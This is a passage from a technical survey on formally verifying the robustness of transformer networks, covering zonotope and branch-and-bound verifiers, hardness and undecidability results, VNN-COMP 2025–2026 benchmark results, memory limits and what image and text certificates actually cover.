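Several current tools use zonotopes or star sets, which resemble zonotopes but put linear constraints on the symbols. Ladner and colleagues include the developers' descriptions of the tools that entered VNN-COMP 2026. PyRAT, which came third, uses several kinds of zonotope and supports transformers and softmax. On a CPU, it also accounts for floating-point rounding, which most proofs ignore. NNV and its successor n2v rely mainly on star sets. Vibecheck, which came second, combines zonotopes and star sets with tuned slopes and branch and bound.

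All four entered the competition's vision transformer benchmark. The benchmark excludes images that a basic CROWN-style method could easily certify, so it is a poor test of whether zonotopes could replace that method on ordinary problems.

CORA, a zonotope tool from the Technical University of Munich, did not enter that benchmark in 2026 or, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), in 2025. In *Out of the Shadows* (2025), CORA matched the best tool on four benchmarks from the 2024 competition, but the comparison left out the vision transformers. In 2026 it did enter a set of image generators, some of which contain a vision transformer, but only five input numbers vary in that set.

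Members of the CORA team have since applied verification to parts of language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined simpler networks that researchers train to imitate or reconstruct a model's internal values so that people can interpret them. For GPT-2, they bounded the largest difference between the original computation and its replacement over a set of possible token vectors. Training with verification in mind lowered this bound by about 90% for one network at layer 6.

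For these proofs, Ladner and Althoff build a new set at each layer from the convex hull of token vectors produced by altered inputs. They do not carry the input region through attention, because the verifiers don't yet scale to the full model. The certificate covers everything in the hull, but an allowed input could still produce token vectors outside it.

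## How far does exact verification get?

The methods described so far can all return "unknown" for a network that is robust. An exact method has to decide every case. This is hard for transformers for several separate reasons, and the proofs of hardness depend on different assumptions.

### ReLU layers

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Running the network is enough to check a proposed input, but no known algorithm always finds a valid one in polynomial time. In robustness verification, such an input is a counterexample. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which is co-NP-complete, and no known method gives every robust network a short proof.

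The proof encodes 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three entries that are variables or negated variables. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of 0s and 1s to the variables makes at least one entry true in every clause.

A small variation of the construction covers robustness itself. Let every input lie in [0, 1], which is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point where all inputs are ½. For a clause with entries a, b and c, where the negation of x is 1 − x, the network computes

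ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 0 when the clause holds and 1 when it fails. For each input x the network also computes

x − ReLU(2x − 1),

which equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, and so is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Let the margin be the sum of all these terms. No term is ever negative, so the margin reaches 0 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The network is therefore robust exactly when the formula has no solution, and one hidden layer is enough.

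(The published proof forces the inputs towards 0 or 1 with a different term, ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) for a small δ, and requires it to lie between 0 and δ. As printed, this fails, because the term is also 0 at x = ½. The term above repairs it.)

This difficulty also applies to transformers. If the value matrices are zero, attention adds nothing to its input, so the block, leaving layer normalisation aside, is a ReLU network with a residual connection.

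### A single attention score

Attention is hard to verify exactly even without ReLUs. Suppose a token with vector x attends to itself, and each of the n entries of x can take any value in [−1, 1]. The token's query and key are both linear functions of x, so the score is a sum of terms M_ij x_i x_j, where the matrix M depends on the query and key weights.

Choose the weights so that the score is the sum of x_i x_j over the edges of some graph with n vertices. With the other entries fixed, the score is linear in each x_i, so its minimum lies at a corner, where every entry is 1 or −1. Such a corner divides the vertices into two groups. An edge between the groups contributes −1 and any other edge contributes 1, so

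score = number of edges − 2 × number of edges between the groups.

Finding the lowest score therefore means finding the division that cuts the most edges. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

For a triangle the score is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. No division cuts more than two of the three edges, so the true minimum is −1. The McCormick planes bound each product separately and give a lower bound of −3, reached when all three entries are 0.

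The construction can encode any graph with up to d vertices, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. It requires the query and key to share their input and the region to be a box. If each query and key entry varied independently in its own interval, a verifier could find the exact minimum by checking the four corners of each product's rectangle. Over a single Euclidean ball, standard methods minimise any quadratic function in polynomial time. They can therefore compute the exact range of a token's first-layer score with itself when only that token is perturbed within an ℓ₂ ball. This argument does not cover deeper layers, where the scores are no longer quadratic functions of the input.

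### Choosing among words

Exact verification is also difficult without continuous perturbations. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) ask whether any prompt in a bounded set can make a language model disclose protected content. Their analysis includes attention models that choose between two output tokens based on the sign of a number.

With a single attention head whose query is fixed, that number has the form

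β + Σ b_i v_i / Σ b_i,

where b_i is the positive, unnormalised weight of the word at position i and v_i is its value. Multiplying by the denominator leaves the sign unchanged and gives Σ b_i (v_i + β). Each position now contributes its own term, so one can pick the worst word for each position separately. With 20 positions and two possible words at each, this takes 40 evaluations, although there are over a million prompts. Vertex-Softmax relies on the same step.

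A sum of two heads has two different denominators, and the problem becomes co-NP-complete, although the hard cases may have exponentially small margins. With two layers of one head each, the problem is still co-NP-complete even if the margins shrink only polynomially, so rounding errors don't explain the difficulty. The easy case extends to some deeper models, where earlier layers may mix neighbouring tokens as long as the final head's value at each position depends on only a short window of words and no feed-forward layer follows that head.

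### When no algorithm exists

Some questions about transformers are undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers all of them correctly, however long it runs. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether an encoder accepts any input at all. The answer depends on the allowed inputs and on the arithmetic:

| Length of the input | Arithmetic | Difficulty |
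|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact, or with precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens, time measured against n | Any computable encoder | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, time measured against the number of digits of n | Any computable encoder | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Unlimited | A fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

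The undecidability proof uses the problem of deciding whether a set of tiles, with rules for which tiles may be neighbours, can fill a triangular array of some size. No algorithm can solve every case of this problem. Sälzer and colleagues build a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly the token sequences that spell out a valid tiling. Since a tiling can have any size, the encoder has to handle inputs of any length. The construction fails with a fixed number of bits because the encoder can't distinguish arbitrarily many positions. If a fixed-precision encoder accepts at least one input, it accepts one of at most exponential length, so the search can stop at that length.

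This encoder uses hardmax, which attends only to the tokens with the highest score, and the paper did not settle the softmax case. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) then proved undecidability for softmax transformers with just two attention layers, no position vectors and no masking. Their transformers can test polynomial equations in the numbers of times that different tokens occur. An algorithm that decides whether such a transformer accepts at least one text could therefore decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich showed that no algorithm can do that in general.

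Robustness is still decidable for a deployed model, because local robustness fixes the number of tokens and real models compute with a fixed number of bits. A classifier that reads 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 has about 10⁵⁷³ possible inputs, so an exhaustive search would finish in principle but not in practice. The NP-hardness results are the relevant ones for such a model, but they describe how the worst case grows across a family of problems, and any particular network may be much easier to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that comparing two transformers of a simplified kind can require exponential memory, but still encourages researchers to try techniques from software and hardware verification on them.

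### Replacing softmax to get an exact model

Mixed-integer solvers can verify small ReLU networks exactly, because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces and a 0–1 variable can record which one applies. Softmax has no straight pieces. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, therefore verified transformers that use sparsemax instead. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score in a row and replaces negative results with 0:

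weight of token i = max(s_i − τ, 0),

with τ set so that the weights add up to 1. For two tokens with scores t and 0, the first weight is (1 + t)/2 when t is between −1 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. At t = 0.5 it is 0.75, where softmax gives 0.62, and at t = 1.5 it is 1, where softmax gives 0.82.

To encode a row of scores exactly, the solver needs variables for three steps:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, with a table of 0–1 variables that says which score goes to which place.
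2. Decide which scores get a positive weight. The k-th highest score s_k does if ρ_k = 1 + k·s_k − (s₁ + … + s_k) is positive, and a 0–1 variable ζ_k records the answer.
3. Add up the scores that get a positive weight, subtract 1 and divide by their number, which gives τ.

Two inequalities tie ζ_k to ρ_k:

ρ_k ≤ ζ_k and −ρ_k + 0.000001 ≤ M(1 − ζ_k),

where M is a sufficiently large constant. If ζ_k is 0, the first inequality forces ρ_k to be at most 0. If ζ_k is 1, the second forces it to be positive. (The first inequality needs no large constant because ρ_k never exceeds 1.)

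The products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values aren't piecewise linear either, so they remain in the problem as quadratic constraints. The result is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. It minimizes the distance to an input that the network misclassifies, so solving it gives the true radius instead of a lower bound.

Liao and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts from ten time steps of 14 measurements whether a car is about to leave its lane. It has one layer, two heads with vectors of length 4, and about 1,600 neurons. Like Shi and colleagues in 2020, they removed the division from layer normalisation. Only the last time step could change, and the program still had about 2,500 binary variables, 4,000 linear constraints and 700 quadratic ones. On an 18-thread processor, the solving times for five inputs were:

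| Method | Average time (s) | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain encoding | 2,367 | 3,603 |
| With interval bounds on sparsemax | 950 | 2,937 |
| Searching outwards in steps of 0.005 | 278 | 1,277 |
| Interval bounds, and steps of 0.01 | 223 | 644 |

Two of the plain runs hit the time limit of about an hour. An outward search looks for a counterexample at distances from 0 to 0.01, then from 0.01 to 0.02, and so on. It can stop at the first step that contains one, and if time runs out, the steps already cleared give a certified radius.

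Exact radii allow a fair comparison of networks because they don't depend on how loose a verifier's bounds are. The researchers trained five transformers and five feed-forward networks of similar size and checked 20 inputs for each. All 100 feed-forward cases were robust to ℓ₁ changes of 0.01, but only 69 of the 100 transformer cases were, even though the transformers were generally more accurate. Sparsemax did not reduce accuracy on this task, but a proof for a sparsemax model does not apply to an existing softmax model.

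The encoding would be far too large for ViT-Base. Sorting a row of 197 scores takes 197² = 38,809 binary variables. One layer has 197 rows in each of 12 heads, so it would need about 92 million binary variables for sorting alone.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound starts with an ordinary relaxation, so it doesn't need an exact encoding. It then splits the problem wherever the bound is too loose. In the earlier example of x² on [−1, 1], a single split at 0 raises the McCormick lower bound from −1 to 0, the true minimum.

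The number of cases can double with each further split. Take the margin

x₁² + x₂² + … + x_n² + ½,

with every x_i in [−1, 1]. Its true minimum is ½, but without splitting, the planes give ½ − n. Splitting x₁ at 0 raises the bound by 1 in both halves, which isn't enough for a proof if n is 2 or more, so the verifier has to split both halves again at x₂, then all four quarters at x₃, and so on. A case becomes provable only after a split on all n variables. If the verifier always splits at 0, it ends up with 2ⁿ cases, or 1,024 for n = 10 and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 64.

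Many problems are less extreme. If the verifier can immediately prove one half of every split, k splits produce only k + 1 cases. The running time therefore depends on how quickly the bounds eliminate cases and which splits the verifier makes first.

In a ReLU network, the process ends once every ReLU is fixed on one side of 0, because the remaining problem is a linear program. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ of these linear programs, and Katz and colleagues observed that solvers which enumerate them run into this worst case in practice. Their solver, Reluplex, splits a ReLU only when other corrections fail. They used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that Reluplex is also a form of branch and bound, in which each split creates one problem for each side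 of the ReLU.

Products and exponentials never become linear, however small the interval, so no finite number of splits makes the relaxations exact. But the relaxations approach the true function as the cases shrink. If the true minimum margin is positive, splitting the input region finely enough proves it, and if it is negative, a search over the small cases eventually finds a counterexample. The process may go on forever only when the minimum is exactly 0.

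### Splitting inside the network

The most direct method is to split the input region. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN does this for control problems. It uses the affine lower bound from the last backward pass to split the input with the largest product of coefficient size and interval width. A graphics card can bound tens of thousands of cases at once, enough for the number of cases to double about 15 times. That suits a controller with a few inputs, but a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 input numbers, and halving the range of each would create 2³⁰⁷² cases.

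For larger inputs, verifiers split values inside the network. GenBaB (Shi et al., 2024), now part of α,β-CROWN, extends this from ReLUs to other nonlinear operations, including products, exponentials and division. It keeps a pool of unproved cases. In each round it takes a batch, splits each case in two by dividing the range of one value, bounds both halves, and puts any half it can't prove back in the pool. The proof is complete when the pool is empty.

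A ReLU has only one sensible splitting point, 0. For other functions, GenBaB looks for the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on both sides. Take eᵗ on [−3, 3], with the line through the endpoints above and the tangent at the middle below:

| Splitting point | Total area between the lines |
|---|---|
| None | 54.4 |
| 0, the middle | 19.1 |
| 1.25, the best point | 11.7 |

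The best point lies to the right because the curve bends most there. Finding it during the proof would take too long, so GenBaB computes the best points in advance for a grid of intervals between −5 and 5 and stores them in a table. Computing the table took about 12 minutes for a vision transformer and is necessary only once per model.

The verifier must also decide which value to split. Computing the new margin bound for every candidate would take too much computation, so GenBaB estimates it. During the first pass, it stores affine bounds on each value in terms of the input. To test a candidate, it recomputes only the relaxation of the operations that use the value directly, then substitutes the stored bounds to express the result directly in terms of the input. On a four-layer network that uses the sine function, tuning without splits proved 4 of 100 difficult cases. Splitting in the middle,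 with an older rule for choosing the value, raised this to 9. Choosing the value with the new estimate raised it to 56, and adding the precomputed split points raised it to 60.

### How a split changes the bound

A split narrows the range of one value z, which tightens the relaxation of the next operation. But the backward pass still ends by minimising over the whole input region, including inputs that don't belong to the case. Suppose the case is z ≥ p and the verifier has the bound m ≥ Λz + c. Since p − z is never positive in this case,

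m ≥ Λz + c + β(p − z) for any β ≥ 0.

β is a Lagrange multiplier, and the verifier tunes it together with the α's. For example, let z = x with x in [−1, 1], let the margin be x + 0.5, and consider the case x ≥ 0. Without β, the lower bound is −0.5, reached at x = −1, which is outside the case. With β = 1, the two x terms cancel and the bound is 0.5, the true minimum for this case.

Because GenBaB updates only the range of the value it splits, one split does little to tighten the bounds on attention. In ViT-Base, each query entry appears in only 197 of the roughly 30 million query–key products in its layer. Halving the entry's range halves the average gap between each of those 197 products and its plane, but the verifier would have to split all 151,296 query entries to halve the gaps across the whole layer.

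### Results on attention networks

On the four small vision transformers from the earlier comparison with tuning, GenBaB left 58 of the 300 difficult images with neither a proof nor a counterexample. The zonotope verifier DeepT proved only 2 of the 300. The researchers had trained these models on attacked images. They note that ordinary training leaves networks so vulnerable that they can be verified only for much smaller changes.

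They also ran GenBaB on the three MNIST attention networks that Wei and colleagues had used to test their softmax bounds. The table shows how many of 500 images each method certified at ε = 0.02. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound method can certify more:

| Network | Softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Attack found nothing |
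|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

GenBaB left 13 images undecided on the small network, 24 on the medium one, and 250, half of the test set, on the large one. Before any splitting, α,β-CROWN certified fewer images on the large network than the bounds of Wei and colleagues did, so its relaxation was already loose. A tighter softmax bound might therefore help more than extra time, especially since branch and bound took minutes per problem on the small attention blocks that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested.

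GenBaB settled all 23 problems in one benchmark, which checks whether a network's operating plan for power plants respects physical constraints involving products and sines. An attack found a counterexample for one problem, and GenBaB proved the other 22, 16 of them without splitting.

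## How large a transformer can be verified today, and what does the certificate cover?

VNN-COMP offers the most direct comparison of verifiers on a transformer. The α,β-CROWN team based the competition's vision transformer benchmark on its work on GenBaB. The benchmark has two models, which classify CIFAR-10 images of 32 × 32 pixels. Ladner and colleagues describe them in the 2026 competition report:

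| | Smaller patch count | Larger patch count |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 59.8% | 62.2% |

The models have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. They use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. At test time, batch normalisation applies fixed averages, so it is an affine map and needs no relaxation.

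Each of the 3,072 pixel values may change by up to 1/255. The team kept 100 images per model, after removing those for which an attack succeeded and those that a basic CROWN-style method could easily certify. Each tool gets 100 seconds per image. The table shows how many of the 200 cases each tool proved in 2026 and, from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, in the year before:

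| Tool | Proved in 2025 | Proved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | did not enter | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 125 | 123 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 111 |
| PyRAT | 83 | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 67 | 63 |
| n2v | did not enter | 20 |

No tool found a counterexample in either year.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported a proof for every image, typically after about one second, but this result is doubtful. On the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses convolutional networks, ACT proved only 35 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. It also returned ten wrong results on two other benchmarks. A wrong proof on the vision transformers would probably go unnoticed, because the benchmark's designers removed most images with known counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers.

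Leaving ACT aside, the best tool proves about 62% of the cases, as it did a year earlier, so there is no sign of progress on this benchmark. The small declines from 2025 to 2026 don't show that the tools got worse, since the images may have changed. (The organisers evidently drew new cases for another benchmark, safeNLP, because its split between true and false properties differs between the two years.) The strongest newcomer apart from ACT was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months, using an AI coding tool to write the program.

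Convolutional networks reach much higher certified accuracy than transformers. Ladner and colleagues also report results for a seven-layer convolutional network trained for certification on CIFAR-10. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of the 10,000 test images against changes of 2/255, twice the size used for the transformers. Neither transformer classifies that large a share correctly even when the images are unchanged.

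### Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than ViT-Base has. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, 15 in less than half a minute each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. The properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values.

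The competition's image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five varying inputs, and the two best tools settled 20 of the 21 cases. So a verifier can handle a network with tens of millions of parameters if few inputs vary or if its operations are easy to relax. The vision transformers in the main benchmark are about a thousand times smaller, but thousands of their inputs vary, and attention multiplies together values that depend on those inputs.

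The number of attention scores is a better measure. The three-layer benchmark model has 16 patches, so even with a class token it has at most 17² × 3 = 867 scores per layer. ViT-Base has 465,708 per layer, over 500 times as many, and it has four times as many layers.

### Verified models beside models in use

Text verifiers have handled larger networks than image verifiers, but with much smaller perturbations, usually to a single word. The widest models in Liu and colleagues' experiments have six layers and vectors of length 512, which implies about 6 million parameters in the attention layers alone. TinyBERT has about 14.5 million parameters, but roughly two thirds are in its embedding table, which is not part of the proof because the perturbation is applied to the word vectors. The GaLileo experiments covered networks with up to twelve layers, but the certified radii were very small.

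For comparison, Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight language model released in 2024, has 126 layers.

| Model | Layers | Input | Parameters | What verifiers have proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition vision transformers | 2–3 | 4–16 patches | 68,000–76,000 | Predictions, with every pixel changing |
| Liu and colleagues' deepest model | 6 | One text | Over 6 million | Predictions, with one word vector changing |
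| TinyBERT | 4 | One text | 14.5 million | Predictions, with one word vector changing |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 12 | Up to 1,024 tokens | 124 million | Properties of individual parts |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 197 tokens | 86 million | Shown for scale |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | Up to 128,000 tokens | 405 billion | Shown for scale |

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies attention in the first two layers of a full-sized, pre-trained GPT-2, but not the model's predictions. A polynomial zonotope for one attention score would need 768², or about 590,000, terms. The method avoids storing them by computing bounds directly from the quadratic formula for the score, and takes about a second per sample. For the second layer, it encloses the whole first layer in a zonotope with symbols shared across all tokens.

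In the same experiments, CROWN did better than interval propagation on the small models but worse on GPT-2, so results on small models don't always carry over to large ones. Ladner and Althoff also work with GPT-2, but they bound the error of simpler networks that stand in for parts of it.

*ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen, may already report a larger result. It works towards verifying large GPT models, and Ladner and colleagues list it among NeuralSAT's publications.

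### Where the memory goes

Standard implementations of bound propagation keep all the network's weights and all the coefficient matrices on one graphics card. For transformers, the coefficients take up far more memory than the weights.

Consider a backward pass that bounds every attention score in one layer. Each score depends on one query and one key, and so on two tokens from the layer before. But those two tokens depend on every token one layer further back. Two layers back, the bound on a single score can therefore have a coefficient for every attention weight. With n tokens and H heads, that gives

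(Hn²) × (Hn²) = H²n⁴

coefficients for the lower bounds and as many for the upper bounds. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the memory by 16.

At four bytes per coefficient, the three-layer benchmark model needs about 6 megabytes for this step. ViT-Base, whose weights take up about 0.34 gigabytes, would need 1.7 terabytes, enough to fill more than 70 of the 24-gigabyte cards used in the competition.

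A verifier can stay within its memory by bounding a few thousand scores at a time. This doesn't reduce the total amount of arithmetic, so running time becomes the limit.

Tuning makes batching less useful because a verifier can discard a coefficient matrix after each pass but has to keep every slope parameter α for the next gradient step. The 10¹⁴ α's estimated earlier for the last layer's scores in a 12-layer encoder would take 400 terabytes.

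Branch and bound further increases the number of α's, because each case can have its own set while all cases share the same weights. In tests on non-transformer networks, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the α's, not the weights, used the most memory when α-CROWN ran with branch and bound.

### Splitting a proof across graphics cards

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models across multiple GPUs to work with the library that α,β-CROWN is built on. They tested both on two GPUs.

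In *fully sharded data parallelism*, each card permanently stores only a share of every weight matrix. Just before the verifier processes a layer, the cards exchange their shares so that each has the full matrix, which they delete as soon as the layer is done. The arithmetic is the same as on a single card, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide feed-forward networks, and memory use before the bound computation started was 80–90% lower. A branch-and-bound proof for a convolutional CIFAR-100 network was also completed this way.

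The saving is limited because each card still holds full coefficient matrices. For a network with d layers of width h, let C be the number of coefficient matrices in memory at once and P the number of cards. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak memory, counted in stored numbers, as

one card: (d + C)h²,
P cards: (d/P + 1 + C)h² on each.

With d = 4 and C = 2, two cards reduce the peak from 6h² to 5h². No number of cards can reduce it below 3h². The measured savings were larger than the formula predicts, which the researchers attribute to other overheads of the single-card program. A transformer like ViT-Base would benefit much less because its weights are a small part of the total.

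*Tensor parallelism* also splits the coefficient matrices. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it reduced peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per card, almost exactly half. But computing tight intermediate bounds inside the split layers would require the cards to communicate at every step. The implementation uses intervals there instead, and the bounds get worse with depth. The table shows the largest difference from the single-card lower bounds on competition networks for digit recognition:

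| Network | Largest loss in the lower bound |
|---|---|
| 256 neurons per layer, depth 2 | 0.00000006 |
| 256 neurons per layer, depth 4 | 5.64 |
| 256 neurons per layer, depth 6 | 792 |

The bounds remain sound, but a margin bound that is too low by hundreds is useless for a proof.

A third technique, pipeline parallelism, assigns different layers to different cards. Vorobyov and Ilyushin rejected it because each backward pass runs through all the layers, so the cards would have to keep sending each other full weight matrices.

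None of these tests used a transformer. The results suggest that a useful scheme for attention would have to split the coefficients and α's while keeping the tight intermediate bounds. The communication this requires could reduce the benefit.

### What an image certificate covers

A certificate covers one input and the region around it, and an input outside that region needs a separate proof. In the vision transformer benchmark, the region allows each pixel value to change by up to 1/255, which is one brightness level in an 8-bit image. If each of the 3,072 values can stay the same, go up by one level or go down by one level, the region contains 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, 8-bit images.

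The images covered by the certificate all look the same to a person. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values by far more than one level, so the certificate doesn't cover that change. It also doesn't cover a rotation, a shadow or a sticker on the object.

Some of these changes can be verified by describing them with a few numbers and letting those numbers vary instead. Another competition benchmark does this for sheared handwritten digits. It places a network that generates the sheared images in front of the classifier, so the proof covers the distortions that this network can generate.

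### What a text certificate covers

The gap between the certified region and realistic changes is wider for text than for images, because a word can't change slightly the way a pixel can. The model only receives vectors from a finite embedding table, with position vectors added, so a ball around one word's vector may contain no other word. In that case the certificate is correct but covers no alternative sentence.

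A ball large enough to contain a synonym also contains all the vectors between the original word and the synonym. These match no word, so the proof can fail because of an input that nobody could type. The ball may also contain unrelated words that ought to change the prediction.

In Shi and colleagues' three-layer Yelp models, the average certified ℓ₂ radius was only 7% of the distance to the nearest word that flipped the prediction. We can't tell from this average whether the certificates cover any harmless word substitutions, because it doesn't show how many other words lie within the radius.

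The safeNLP benchmark starts from actual sentences instead. Marco Casadio and colleagues took sentences from two collections, one of questions asking whether a chatbot is human and one of medical queries. They generated variants of each by changing characters and words and by having a language model paraphrase it. A transformer called Sentence-BERT turned the variants into vectors, and the smallest box containing them became the region to verify. The task is to prove that a small classifier assigns every point in the box to the correct class.

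In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 cases. They proved 418 and found counterexamples for the other 662, or 61%. Neither verdict translates directly into a statement about sentences:

- A proof covers all the generated variants, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.
- A counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence with that vector.

The proof also does not cover the transformer, because the box is built from vectors that Sentence-BERT has already computed. The verified classifier has 30 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and about 4,000 parameters. Casadio and colleagues suggest using such classifiers to screen the inputs of larger language systems. The guarantee would then cover the screening decision but not what the larger system does afterwards.

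### One word at a time

Most of the text results perturb one word at a time, and such certificates don't add up to one for the whole sentence. Suppose two words have one-dimensional vectors that move by x₁ and x₂, and the margin is

1 − x₁ − x₂.

If only one word moves, the prediction is safe for any change below 1, but if both move by 0.5, the margin is 0 and the prediction is no longer safe. The radius for both words together is therefore half the radius for either word alone. With 32 words that all have the same effect, the radius for all of them together would be one thirty-second of the radius for one word.

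Shi and colleagues' two-word certificates and DeepT's synonym certificates cover several changes at once, but they fix the number of tokens. Adding "not" to a sentence or deleting a word changes that number, and a spelling mistake can too if it makes the tokeniser split the word differently. Certifying such edits requires either a separate proof for each length or a different way of describing the inputs.

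Certificates for text models without the division in layer normalisation don't carry over to standard models either.

### From real numbers to a running program

The rounding differences that Szász and colleagues exploited also matter for ordinary networks when the margin is small. In single precision, summing a dot product of 768 terms can cause an error of up to about 0.00005 times the sum of the terms' absolute values, and this error passes through later layers. If a verifier proves that the margin is at least 0.00001, the running program might still predict the wrong class. Rounding in the verifier's own calculations can also make its bounds invalid unless it rounds them outwards.

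This has caused problems in the competition. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it met the required conditions within a small tolerance. But a property can hold under the exact conditions and fail once they are relaxed, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample to it.

The 2025 results include scores with and without a tolerance. Without one, NNV earned points for 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 cases, and α,β-CROWN earned points for 29 counterexamples. These total 219, so the tools must have contradicted each other in at least 19 cases. With a small tolerance, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and NNV dropped from first place on the benchmark to a score of zero. Rounding may not be the only cause, because NNV also uses a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

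The same thing happened on a benchmark designed to test soundness. α,β-CROWN returned counterexamples for all 50 cases and CORA returned proofs for 18 of the same cases, but neither was penalised under the zero-tolerance rule.

For 2026, the organisers changed the rules. The input of a counterexample must lie exactly within the allowed region. They then run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program and check the output:

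| Output of the reference run | Points for the counterexample | Can refute another tool's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | Full | Yes |
| Violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001 | Full | No |

Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so other software or hardware could give a different result for a case very close to the boundary. Specifying the software makes the verdict repeatable, but the verdict may not hold for every implementation of the network.

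A practical remedy is to bound how much rounding can change the margin and prove that the margin exceeds that bound. The proof then also covers the running program. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that an independent program can check. This would catch bugs in the verifier, but it would cover the deployed network only if the proof also accounted for that network's rounding.

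## What do methods that reach larger models give up?

The verifiers described so far take an existing network and try to prove that no change within a region alters its prediction. Four other approaches reach larger models or larger regions by giving up part of that task:

| Approach | What it needs | What it guarantees | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | A network trained to suit fast bounds | No input in the region changes the prediction | Small text transformers |
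| Lipschitz bounds | A network built to limit its own sensitivity | No change below a radius alters the prediction | 2 billion parameters, without attention |
| Randomised smoothing | Many runs on noisy copies of the input | The same, with high confidence, for a different classifier | Any classifier that is cheap enough to run many times |
| Output probabilities | The model's next-token probabilities | How likely a response to one fixed prompt is to have a property | 70 billion parameters |

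### Certified training

Ordinary training lowers the loss at each training input. Training for robustness would ideally lower the highest loss in the region around that input, but finding the highest loss is as hard as verification. Adversarial training runs an attack and lowers the loss at the input the attack finds. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, this minimises a lower bound on the highest loss, so it doesn't guarantee that the highest loss is small. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the highest loss instead.

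Let m_k be the margin against class k alone. The usual classification loss is

log(1 + Σ e^(−m_k)), with the sum over all k other than the correct class.

The loss falls when any margin m_k rises, so substituting a lower bound for each m_k gives an upper bound on the worst loss. Suppose there is one rival class, the true minimum margin is 1, an attack finds an input with margin 1.2, and a verifier proves only that the margin is at least −1. The true worst loss is 0.31, but adversarial training uses a loss of 0.26 and certified training uses 1.31. Gradient steps can lower the certified loss by making the network more robust or by changing its weights so that the bounds become tighter.

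*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) trains transformers this way to classify sentiment in SST sentences. An attacker may replace up to six words with synonyms from a fixed list. The final affine bound on the margin is a sum with one term per word, so the worst attack replaces the words whose terms can fall furthest. If the bound is 0.6 for the original sentence and the worst synonyms for three of its words would lower it by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the worst single replacement leaves 0.1 and the worst two leave −0.1. The verifier can then certify the sentence against one replacement but not two.

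The fastest version of the method computes all intermediate bounds with intervals and runs a single backward pass for the output. The table shows how many test sentences the transformers classified correctly, and for how many the verifier also proved that no allowed replacement changes the result:

| Training | Verified with | Accuracy | Certified, 1 word | Certified, 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
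| Ordinary | Intervals | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary | Forward and backward affine bounds | 82.0% | 65.0% | 38.7% |
| Certified | Intervals | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Certified | Intervals and one backward pass | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

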